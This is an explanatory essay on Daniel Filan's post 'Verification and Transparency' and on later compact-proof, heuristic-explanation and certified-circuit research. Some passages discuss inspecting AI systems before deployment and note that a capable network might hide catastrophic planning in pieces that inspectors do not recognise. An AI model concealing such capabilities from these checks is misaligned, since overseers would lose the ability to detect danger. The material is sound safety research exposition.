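# Daniel Filan's "Verification and Transparency"

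## What does Filan's post argue?

"Verification and Transparency" is a short post by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan about two ways to find out what a piece of software does. Verification means stating a property the software should have and using a program to prove or disprove that it does. Transparency means using tools to make clear how the software works, so that people can study it. Most researchers now call this "interpretability". Filan claims that verification and transparency are "intimately related".

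The relation between verification and transparency matters most for neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit its examples. Nobody writes out the rules the network follows, and a person who looks at the finished numbers learns almost nothing from them.

Filan published the post, which is about 500 words long, on 8 August 2019 (UTC) on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites where AI safety researchers share informal work. He was a doctoral student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, supervised by Stuart Russell, according to *Spotlights* from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed the post in its newsletter among those by its "staff and interns",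 so Filan apparently spent some time there too. He had already written about the subject in an earlier post, which CHAI announced in a 2018 notice, *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning*.

Filan opens with an "epistemic status", a line that authors on these sites often include to say how much thought lies behind a piece. He writes that he had thought about the topic in general for a while, and had recently given it half an hour of somewhat focused attention. Filan draws a distinction and gives a few examples, without a theorem or experiment.

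### The four examples

One of Filan's examples of verification is a proof that an alleged compiler does what it should. A compiler translates source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs, and a fault in it can make a correct program misbehave. Filan points to the system in *CakeML*, which Kumar, Myreen and colleagues (2014) describe as a verified implementation of the programming language ML. They wrote a specification, an exact statement of the property to prove, which defines in formal logic what every program in their version of ML should do. Then, using a program that checks each step of a proof, they proved that their machine code does one of three things when run on a finite input: it stops with output that the specification allows, runs forever after producing output that the specification allows, or stops with an out-of-memory message.

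The theorem's value is limited by the quality of its specification. Kumar and colleagues expect their programs to give the same results on ordinary ML systems, but they did not prove this against ML's official definition. Their informal wording of the theorem, taken literally, would also be true of a system that always ran out of memory.

Filan's other example of verification is a proof that a neural network's classifications stay the same under small changes to its inputs. A classifier network takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, scores each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers discovered that small changes to an input can flip the label. According to *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021), that discovery helped lead specialists in formal proof to work on neural networks. They most often try to prove robustness,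 which *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines as every input in a small neighbourhood of a given input having the same label as that input.

Filan's first example of transparency is publishing source code. If a company ships a program only as machine code, the program will run, but hardly anyone can read it. If the company also shares the source code, as the open-source movement urges, other programmers can see how the program works.

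He also mentions displays of the inputs that a network's neurons, its small computing units, respond to, citing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018). They worked with GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images. They paired each neuron's response with a computed picture of what that neuron detects, and sorted the pairs by the strength of the response. Many of the pictures resembled things people have words for, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The researchers could then estimate how much a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label "labrador retriever". Filan calls the output of such a tool a "transparency artefact", and published source code also counts as one.

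### The neural-network verification problem

The standard question for a neural-network verifier is whether any x in B has f(x) in S, where f is the network, B is a set of allowed inputs and S is a set of unsafe outputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses the convention that the verifier answers "No" if such an input exists, because the network then lacks the property being checked, and "Yes" if none exists. One bad input is enough to establish a "No". Testing inputs one at a time can never establish a "Yes" when B is infinite, as it usually is, because the answer has to hold for every input in B.

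Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, give the example of a network that controls a machine. B contains the machine's valid states, and S contains the control actions that engineers already know are unsafe. Robustness fits the same form, with B containing every image within a small distance ε of a given photograph, and S containing every set of scores in which another label scores higher than the original.

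A toy network with one input, x, shows what a verifier has to do. It has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1), and the correct label leads the only other label by ½ + h₁ − h₂. The allowed inputs run from 0 to 2, and an output is unsafe if the lead is below zero. A fast method bounds each neuron separately. This gives h₁ of at least 0 and h₂ of at most 1, so the lead is at least −½, which doesn't rule out an unsafe output. An exact method splits the problem at x = 1. Up to that point, h₂ is 0 and the lead is ½ + x, which is at least ½. Beyond it, h₁ − h₂ is always 1, so the lead is 1½. The verifier therefore returns "Yes", because no allowed input gives an unsafe output.

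Each additional neuron of this kind can double the number of cases. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers can find an exact solution when the network and the specification are made of straight-line pieces, as in the toy example, but that in practice they often only prove bounds on the output, which leave room for approximation error.

### From a shared purpose to different procedures

Filan starts from the premise that, aesthetic cases aside, people make a system transparent so that some audience can learn about it. He adds that the audience's knowledge must be "intimately and necessarily entangled with the actual facts about the system". For example, a user might believe that a program stores no passwords because she read it in the vendor's brochure. She may be right, but she would believe the same thing if the program stored all of them. A user who has read and understood the source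 code has better grounds for the belief, because a program that stored passwords would have had different source code.

Someone with knowledge of this second, entangled sort has in effect checked that the system has certain properties. Transparency therefore serves to let users verify properties, and verification serves the same end. This is the whole of the case for likeness, and Filan's heading for it is only that the two are "sort of the same". (The word "complementary" came from a commenter.)

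Filan defines verification as something a program does by proving, but his argument uses "verify" more broadly, to cover a person coming to know something by any means. The argument supports the idea that transparency and verification share a purpose, but their methods could still have little in common. Filan himself asks why typical transparency methods look so unlike typical verification methods if the purpose is the same.

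Filan argues that verification and transparency differ in when the user has to choose a proposition. A verification system usually needs one before it can start, and then it tries to prove or disprove it. A transparency tool supplies an artefact that makes many propositions easier to settle, including ones that nobody had in mind when they built the tool. The user can look at the artefact, think of a small claim that seems worth checking, check it, and use the result to think of another.

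In the work on GoogLeNet, for example, once Olah and colleagues had a picture for each neuron, they could see that the network contains several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different droopiness and length and in different surroundings. They also found neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats and cars. It is hard to imagine anyone writing down "does some neuron respond to both cats and cars?" as a specification before seeing the pictures, but afterwards the question is obvious, and it leads directly to asking how such a neuron affects the final label.

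### Type signatures and textbooks

Filan noticed that many things serve both purposes, and he gives two examples. One is the type signature in a strongly typed programming language, a short statement of what kind of data a function takes and returns. In ML, a function with the signature "int -> bool" takes a whole number and returns true or false. The compiler checks these signatures before the program runs, which proves that certain errors cannot occur. The signatures also give a person reading the program a better sense of what each function does.

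CakeML shows how much people can rely on verification. Kumar and colleagues' proof about the CakeML compiler assumes that the programs it compiles never run into a type error. They could assume this because they had a separate theorem that programs that pass the type rules never do.

The other example is a mathematics textbook. Its author proves many theorems and lemmas, and readers come to understand the objects involved by browsing them and seeing how the proofs fit together. This example is looser than type signatures, since a textbook doesn't describe a software system and its proofs usually don't come from a program. But it adds to the argument because each theorem answers one definite question, as a verifier's result does, while the whole collection is an artefact that readers can explore.

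### What each approach requires

Filan mentions some drawbacks of the two approaches in passing, and others follow from what he writes.

Filan says verification requires a proposition from the user and a program that attempts to prove it. The field's annual contest has both, and the tools play no part in deciding what is worth proving. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers use one standard file format for the networks and another for the specifications, and compare the tools on speed and how well they scale.

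Specifying the property to verify can be the hard part. Nobody has an exact definition of the set of all photographs of dogs, so nobody can ask a verifier to prove that a network recognises dogs. Robustness avoids this problem by requiring only that the label stay the same near a photograph somebody has already labelled, so a network that gives the same wrong label to every image in that area can pass. Discussing training, Olah and colleagues similarly remark that many of the things people want from a model are subtle and hard to describe mathematically.

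Having a program do the proving takes computing time, a requirement Filan doesn't mention. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the problem is NP-complete for the most common kinds of network and property, so no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow. According to the same paper, verification becomes difficult in practice for networks of more than a few million neurons. It can also require skilled labour. Kumar and colleagues automated most of the construction of their machine code but proved the main lemma interactively, with people steering the prover.

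Filan states that transparency requires tools and an audience. He also comes close to stating that the tools must be faithful, since a misleading picture would leave its viewer with beliefs not based on the facts. Olah and colleagues discuss this concern at the end of their article. They ask whether a neuron means roughly the same thing from one image to the next, whether the computed picture shows that meaning accurately, and whether anyone should trust the existing methods for estimating what contributed to a label. Their checks on the neurons included looking at the whole range of images that make a neuron respond, and many neurons in GoogLeNet did seem to have a consistent meaning. They were less sure about the estimates, and cited recent work that had found many of the techniques unreliable.

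Because transparency requires an audience, it depends on the reader's skill and time. Source code is transparent only to people who know the language. With neural networks, time is perhaps the worse problem. Olah and colleagues write that it would take "hours of human auditing" to understand the many groups of neurons that each affect a result slightly, and that the tens of thousands of single neurons are too much information to show anyone. They instead compute a small number of groups that summarise a layer's activity. But the summary loses information, and each image needs a new set of groups.

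## What did readers object to, and how did Filan reply?

The post drew only a handful of comments, one of them just a thank-you. The others mostly discuss whether making a system clearer helps people verify it, whether verifying it helps make it clearer, or both.

One commenter, probably Rohin Shah, posted a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. The newsletter belonged to Shah, another doctoral student at CHAI, but by late September eight people were writing its summaries, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

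The draft distinguishes the two approaches by who answers the question. With verification, a program answers questions such as whether an image has an adversarial example (a slightly altered copy that the network labels differently). With transparency, the user gets an artefact and works out from it, for example, why a network labelled a picture as a tennis ball. That question has no yes or no answer, so it can't be given to a verifier as it stands. Someone would first have to turn it into a proposition, such as "the label would change if the ball were grey", which requires already having some idea of what the network responds to.

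The commenter also took from the post that more transparency makes verification easier, and that stronger verification removes the need for more transparency. The first idea is close to Filan's remark that an artefact makes many properties easier to prove, but the second is the commenter's own.

Commenters on *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, another LessWrong post, had argued over something like the second idea. One proposed giving two programming teams scrambled copies of their own machine code to search for bugs, with each team believing the code was the other's. After that, the commenter saw little point in opening the source code for a final review. Someone replied that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can realistically cover only a tiny part of the possibilities. A proof covers every allowed input, so the reply doesn't count against verification in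 Filan's sense. But it suggests how thorough the checking has to be before it can replace reading the code.

### A network with two neurons

A made-up network can illustrate both ideas. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and its output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU(z) means max(0, z), the rule the neurons in the earlier toy network followed. Suppose someone wants an upper bound on y.

The fast method bounds each neuron separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are each at most 1, which gives y ≤ 2. This is true but loose, because the first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1. A person who looks at the formula can see that one neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, so they are never active together. She splits the cases at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is 0 and y = x, and if x ≤ 0, the first neuron is 0 and y = −x. In both cases y ≤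 1, and this bound is tight because y equals 1 at both ends of the range.

An exact verifier would get the same result without human insight. It could check the four on/off combinations of the two neurons, rule out the one where both are on, and prove y ≤ 1 in the remaining cases. So for a network this small, stronger verification does remove the need for transparency.

This gets much harder with a larger network. If a network has twenty inputs, each with its own pair of neurons, and adds up the outputs of all forty neurons, bounding each neuron separately gives a limit of 40, but the true maximum is 20. The neurons have 2⁴⁰ combinations of on and off, about 1.1 trillion. A good verifier could discard many of them early, but a person who has noticed that the network consists of twenty independent pairs needs only forty short cases, two for each pair. Later work on compact proofs measures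 savings of this kind in trained networks.

### Does verification help transparency too?

Another commenter was confused because Filan seemed to be saying that transparency and verification are the same thing, but his examples seemed to show only that transparency enables verification. The commenter asked whether the second claim was closer to what he meant.

Filan first pointed out that he had only called them "sort of the same". He then rejected the narrower reading and admitted he had forgotten to say that verification also enables transparency. Verifying many properties of a system gives its users a "view" from which they can understand it.

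The two-neuron network partly supports him. Suppose someone who has never thought about the formula has a verifier prove that ReLU(−x) is zero whenever x is at least 0, and that ReLU(x) is zero whenever x is at most 0. An active ReLU neuron passes its input on unchanged, so the output must be x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. The two small proofs thus make it clear that the network computes |x|, the absolute value of x.

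But what the person learns depends a lot on which properties they choose. The bound y ≤ 1 would also be true of a network that computed x², or one that always returned 0. Bounds on a thousand narrow ranges of x would trace out the V shape of the function, but they would give no information about the two neurons that produce it. In his reply, Filan asks for a large number of verified properties. To learn how a network works, people also need some of those properties to concern its inner parts, and some idea of which parts to ask about.

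One reader suggested an approach between verification and transparency. A program would find a compact formal property that a system almost satisfies, generate an input that violates it, and show that input to the user. For example, if a network scores loan applications, the program might find that a higher income almost never lowers the score, and then display an applicant for whom it does. Unlike with an ordinary verifier, the user wouldn't have to think of the property herself, but she would have to decide whether the exception is a mistake. Somebody would still have to give the program a set of properties to try.

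### Source code and the program that actually runs

Filan also argued that transparency methods themselves verify things. For example, he wrote that sharing the source code of a binary (a program's machine-code file) verifies that the source compiles into that binary. It also verifies how the binary will use memory, if the programming language makes that explicit.

This is too strong as stated. A vendor can publish harmless source code and ship a binary built from different code. The user in the earlier example, who read the source code and concluded that the program stores no passwords, could then be wrong about the program she is running.

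What the source code gives her is a way to check. She can compile it herself and compare the result with the vendor's file, byte by byte. The two files often differ for innocent reasons, since compilers come in many versions and some of them write the date or a folder name into the file. The comparison therefore works only if the vendor has arranged the build so that other people can repeat it exactly. (She could also just run the copy she compiled and ignore the vendor's.)

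Even if the two files match perfectly, she still has to trust the compiler, because a compromised compiler could put the same hidden code into both. A verified compiler like CakeML's would mostly remove the need for that trust. It wouldn't settle Filan's point about memory, though, because Kumar and colleagues' theorem allows the machine code to stop with an out-of-memory message.

The example fits Filan's wider claim better than it fits the sentence he wrote. The user can learn about her binary from the source code only if somebody has checked that the two match, so the transparency depends on verification. Filan concluded that both approaches provide artefacts that "prove" (his quotation marks) properties of systems, in somewhat different ways.

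### The price of a type checker

The confused commenter also objected to Filan's example of type signatures. They said that a type checker must restrict which programs people can write in order to guarantee that certain errors never occur, and that it rejects some correct programs along with the faulty ones.

To show this, the commenter made up a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about a function closely linked to the prime numbers. If the search finds one, the program then divides one piece of text by another, which is a type error. If the hypothesis is true, the search never ends, so the program never reaches the faulty line. The commenter correctly thought a programmer could write such a search, because the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers, which a computer can test one number at a time.

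In 2019 nobody knew whether the faulty line could ever run. An ordinary type checker rejects the program either way, because it checks every line, even one that can never run.

Someone could build a checker that accepts this program, but nobody can build one that is right about every program. Suppose a checker accepted exactly the programs that never produce a type error. Given any program P without type errors, we could add a last line that divides text by text. The longer program would produce a type error if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. A checker that always gives an answer and never lets an error through must therefore reject some harmless programs.

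The commenter admitted that the example was contrived, but said that programmers do sometimes have to make an extra effort to satisfy a cautious type checker in real work. The commenter also agreed with Filan that type annotations help both the checker and human readers, and so saw a trade-off between expressiveness (the range of programs a language allows) and both verification and transparency.

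Filan agreed that this was important, but replied that the restriction is often an advantage. Sometimes the aim is to make it impossible to create certain malformed systems, such as programs that try to divide one string of text by another. He wrote that these methods work better when people have good reasons to rule out the systems the methods can't handle.

That condition is usually easy to meet for type checkers. Hardly anyone needs a program whose correctness depends on the Riemann hypothesis, and if a type checker rejects a correct program, the programmer can normally rewrite it so that it passes.

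Neural networks are a harder case. A developer could restrict herself to networks small or simple enough to verify, but she would have no particular reason to think the networks she ruled out were the bad ones, and they might well include the most capable. If a network has finitely many ReLU neurons and the specification is piecewise linear, checking it case by case always finishes. Turing's result therefore doesn't prevent verification, but the check may take far too long.

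### Would verification on a larger scale really be transparency?

Filan's example of verification for neural networks is robustness, which concerns only a network's inputs and outputs. Others were already looking for a different kind of verification. At MIRI's 2019 summer fellows programme, the researcher Evan Hubinger wrote a post about corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Shah summarised the post in *AN 63: How architecture search, meta learning, and environment...*, an issue of his newsletter. Nobody can confirm that a system behaves acceptably on all inputs by trying every one, so verification needs a criterion about the structure of the computation.

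The same idea came up in 2021 in the comments on "Transparency and AGI safety", a post that argued for more research on transparency. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do anything humans can do.) To the post's author, transparency seemed necessary to guard against misbehaviour that emerges unexpectedly. Verification seemed unlikely to be enough, because it requires people to characterise the space of possible inputs, which may be arbitrarily large for future systems. The author put this view down to "a failure of my imagination" and didn't offer it as a proof.

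A commenter replied that verification might scale up after all if researchers specified properties of the program itself rather than how its outputs should depend on its inputs. For instance, they might verify a formal property that indicates myopia (concern only with immediate results) or a weak tendency to pursue goals. Transparency would still matter a great deal, because someone would have to translate a formal definition of myopia into a property of actual neural networks.

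Filan agreed, but thought the plan relied mostly on transparency. He said it sounded more like an application of transparency than a scaled-up version of current verification, though he added that this was "just semantics". The commenter accepted that the plan didn't look like current verification scaled up, but objected that transparency is "totally unable to prove anything", and proof was a big part of the plan.

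The two-neuron network gives some support to both of them. That its neurons are never active together is a useful fact about its inner workings, and somebody had to notice that it was worth proving. But the proof that y ≤ 1 comes from the two cases on either side of zero, not from noticing that fact.

Filan and the commenter also disagreed about whether inspecting a network's knowledge would be enough to rule out catastrophe. Filan imagined that people could read off everything a network knows before using it. If an AI meant to run a paperclip factory had learned about biological weapons, they could decide not to switch it on. The commenter objected that a very competent system could come up with catastrophic plans later, so people would need to check properties that rule out catastrophic outcomes. Filan replied that after training stops, and the numbers in the network no longer change, the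 system can plan only with the knowledge it already has. The commenter still expected trouble, because a network might contain nothing that anyone would recognise as knowledge of weapons, yet contain the pieces of that knowledge and local rules for combining them that don't look like a plan.

The commenter also said that more people weren't working on transparency partly because of personal fit, and partly because transparency doesn't seem very useful until other alignment research has worked out what to look for. If the second reason is right, people who use transparency tools also need some sort of specification, though a much vaguer one than a verifier requires, and Filan's contrast between the two approaches is less sharp than his post makes it seem.

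## Does understanding a small network make proofs about it shorter?

If a transparency artefact makes a network's properties easier to prove, as Filan claimed, then someone who understands a network should be able to prove things about it with less work. Several groups have since measured this on small networks, though they weren't testing Filan's post.

The most direct evidence comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers reverse-engineered a network into an algorithm that people can understand, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, and used what they learned to write compact proofs. Checking a compact proof takes far less computation than running the network on every input. Filan interviewed Gross about the work in 2025.

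### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, few enough for a computer to run them all. On average, the models got 99.92% right.

The goal was to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs. This covers much more than robustness, which concerns only inputs near a given one. The property was also easy to specify, because the correct output is the largest of four numbers.

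Each network has one layer with a single attention head, a component that weights each of the four numbers and averages what they contribute to the output. The researchers found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it weights. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one. If the input is 10, 20, 30 and 40, nearly all the weight goes to 40. If it is 49, 49, 49 and 50, the 50 gets only a little over half, so near ties leave the least room for error.

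Two other parts of the network matter little. One is the part of the attention that depends on the order of the numbers. Removing it changed average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%. The other is a direct path through which the last number affects the output without going through the attention head. The researchers worked all this out on one network, then used summary statistics to confirm that it holds for all 151.

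### How each fact removes cases

Each proof has two parts. People write a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates a model's accuracy, and a computer then runs that calculation on a particular model. Since the calculation is by far the longer part, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They compared 102 proof strategies.

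The brute-force proof uses no understanding of the network. It runs the model on every input, takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (141 trillion), and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the attention head averages. Suppose the input is 12, 30, 50 and 20. The 12 and the 30 both pull the average away from the right answer, but together they can't do more harm than the worse of them could do alone. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Order hardly matters, so the researchers also lost little by assuming the worst order each time. The number of cases is now on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the computer can calculate many shared pieces once and reuse them. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million) and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%. Some of the lost accuracy comes from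 the method itself, which counts an input as correct only if the network gets all its simplified versions right.

The sub-cubic proofs go further. The weight a number gets depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number, so the researchers could group all numbers well below the largest and assume that whichever of them appears does as much harm as any of them could. They also replaced the direct path's effect with its worst value over all possible last numbers. The best-performing of these proofs takes about 2²¹ operations (2.1 million) but guarantees only 70.2%.

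Half of that 70.2% guarantee depends on a small algebraic step. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts roughly y, where y can be anything from 0 to 63. Bounding the parts separately gives a worst case of about −63, but that would require y to be 0 in the first part and 63 in the second, which is impossible. Separate bounds went wrong in the same way on the two-neuron network. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of y from the second part into the first, so that only a small remainder needed a separate bound. Without this step, the guarantee falls to 34.9%. The step works well only if the remainder is small, and they knew where to use it because they had seen which parts of the network barely vary.

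The researchers measured how much understanding a proof uses by counting its "unexplained dimensions", the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions hold. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, which is 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the sub-cubic one 2¹³. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer, but this is partly to be expected, since a calculation with fewer free numbers usually takes fewer steps.

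A comparison between the 151 models is more convincing. Some of the proofs treat the whole table of attention scores as one simple pattern that rises with the size of the number. This pattern fits some models better than others, and the bound was tighter for the models it fit better, even though the proofs were equally long. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

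There is less evidence for Filan's other claim, that verification helps transparency. Gross and colleagues did learn something from their proofs. For example, a bound hardly changed when they replaced the direct path's effect with its average, which showed that this effect depends little on the last number. But they write that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

### Why the bounds loosen

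The simple description of the network leaves out many small effects. They look like noise, and in practice they mostly cancel out or stay small. A proof can't rely on that without showing it, so it has to allow for the effects combining in the worst possible way. If a hundred errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 10 away from zero, but the worst case is 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the table of attention scores, which is the product of four smaller tables. Simplifying the finished table introduced only a small error. Simplifying each of the four separately would have made the proof shorter, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They call these errors "structureless" noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they don't build up from layer to layer.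 If so, better interpretability wouldn't fix the problem, because there would be nothing more to understand.

### Other networks, and proofs nobody has to write by hand

Later work used compact proofs to judge between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn operations such as combining two reorderings of a list. Researchers had explained such networks in different ways. The paper turned its own explanation and an earlier one into proofs, and its own gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, measuring accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof.

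In all this work, someone had to write a new argument by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), with Gross among its authors, outlines a way round this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of "features" from one shared list. The researchers showed how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The proof tracks the gap between the model's real activity and the crosscoder's description of it:

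error after a layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + new error from this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could be 1,024 times as large after the tenth.

They tried this on language models that write simple stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. The bound was worthless for a whole model, but not for a single layer of the type they studied. Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, they preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, compared with 10% without the penalty. *Interactions between crosscoder features* presents this as its main contribution, rather than the proofs,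 which are still impractical for large models.

### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' study, drew a stronger conclusion from it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the study, calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal because the notion of proof is "too strict". A proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, and everyone expects about a tenth of them to be zeros, but mathematicians had not proved it.

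ARC's alternative to a proof is a "heuristic explanation", which gives a best guess by assuming there is no structure until someone points some out. For π, the guess is that each digit from 0 to 9 appears one tenth of the time, and it would change if somebody found a pattern in the digits.

ARC tried this on the same four-number network. Its explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms, whereas the proof assumes their worst-case values. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did, but they aren't guaranteed. A network with a proved accuracy of 95.31% can't do worse than that on the inputs covered, while an estimate of 99.9% could be too high if the network contains structure that nobody has noticed. This matters most if the structure is a hidden fault, which is what a safety check is supposed to find.

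ARC also proposed a way to score explanations, called surprise accounting. Take a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output counts as a coin toss, so the 256 TRUEs make 256 bits of surprise. One partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit, and the total, including that bit, falls to about 107. A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, so one of the two halves is always TRUE. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits, and no surprise remains. The best explanation here is also a proof, but the method can score explanations that aren't proofs.

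By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had the more definite target of predicting a network's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims to give people a partial understanding. ARC wants an explanation that an algorithm can use. This goal is some way from transparency in Filan's sense, which requires an audience.

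Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, reached the target for one kind of network. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their method starts from the statistical distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the approximate averages of the neurons' activity, how much they vary together, and finer corrections, all without running the network on any input. In theory, when each layer has n neurons and n is large enough, the best version is n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations that sampling did. It did especially well on rare events, which random inputs may never trigger.

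These networks had random weights, though, so they contained no learned structure to point out. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. In June 2026 ARC's Mike Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about using structure in this way. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director that summer, gave its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He wrote in *returning to arc* that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

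### Using a verifier to find a circuit

Hadad and colleagues did the reverse, using verification to improve a transparency method. To find the circuit behind a behaviour, researchers often remove parts of a network one at a time, for example by setting their activity to zero, and keep each removal if the output stays about the same. They normally check this on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may match the network on those inputs but differ from it on others that are almost identical.

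A standard verifier takes one network, but checking whether a circuit matches its network involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which feeds the same input to both halves and outputs both sets of scores. In the notation of the standard verification question, B contains every input within a small distance of chosen images, and S contains every output in which the two halves' scores for the correct label differ by more than a set tolerance. If the verifier returns "Yes", those two scores differ by no more than the tolerance for every input in B.

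Their procedure starts with the whole network and tries removing each part in turn, from the last layers to the first. It leaves a part out only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. They tested it on four small vision networks, one each for everyday photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The parts were single neurons in the digit network and, in the other three, filters that each detect a pattern anywhere in an image.

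| Network | Parts | Average circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that matched throughout B | Certified circuits that did | Average time, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

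(The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

The 100% is expected, because the procedure rejects any removal that the verifier can't certify. The failures of the sampled circuits are more informative, although the comparison puts sampling at a slight disadvantage: each circuit had to match the network on only three images, and nobody searched nearby for inputs where it failed. Certification made the circuits only slightly larger, but it took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long, on networks that are tiny by current standards.

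Guaranteeing a circuit over a wider range of inputs can also make it almost as hard to study as the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues raised the maximum change to each pixel of the digits from 0.01 to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits stayed valid across that range, and the certified circuits grew to almost 29 of the network's 34 neurons.

Setting the removed parts to zero is a rather arbitrary choice, since they might never all be zero in normal use. In a second experiment, the verifier had to certify that the circuit would still match if the removed parts took any values that inputs in a given region could produce. Of the circuits found by setting the removed parts to zero or to their average, only 33% to 63% passed this test, depending on the network. The certified circuits all passed, but on CIFAR-10 they took about an hour and a half each to find, on average.

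Even a certified circuit can contain parts it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms cancel, so the third is enough. But removing either of the first two alone changes the output, so a procedure that tries removing one part at a time keeps all three, and a reader might mistake the useless pair for part of the mechanism. They proved that, under certain conditions, this can't happen if the circuit has to pass both kinds of test.

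They also compared two circuits for a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird and found that the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled one lacked. In a slightly altered copy of the picture, much of the alteration lay beneath the bird, and the extra filter was the only one in that layer of the circuit to respond strongly and positively there. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the filter may help keep the circuit's output steady. The verifier had established that the circuit including this filter matched the network, but people had to look at the pictures to form an idea of what the filter was for.

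## Can the two approaches show that a large model is safe?

In a 2018 post, "Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning", Filan proposed turning all or part of a trained network into pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or real code that describes how the network works. Developers could read the result and correct what they didn't like, without first building a test environment secure enough to run the system in.

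Filan set out the larger plan in 2020, in "An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment". He wrote that he wanted people to understand the AI systems that others build, and that he had no favourite design for a safe one. He hoped developers would inspect a system before deployment and withhold it if it was dangerous. They would mainly check whether it had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and whether it might try.

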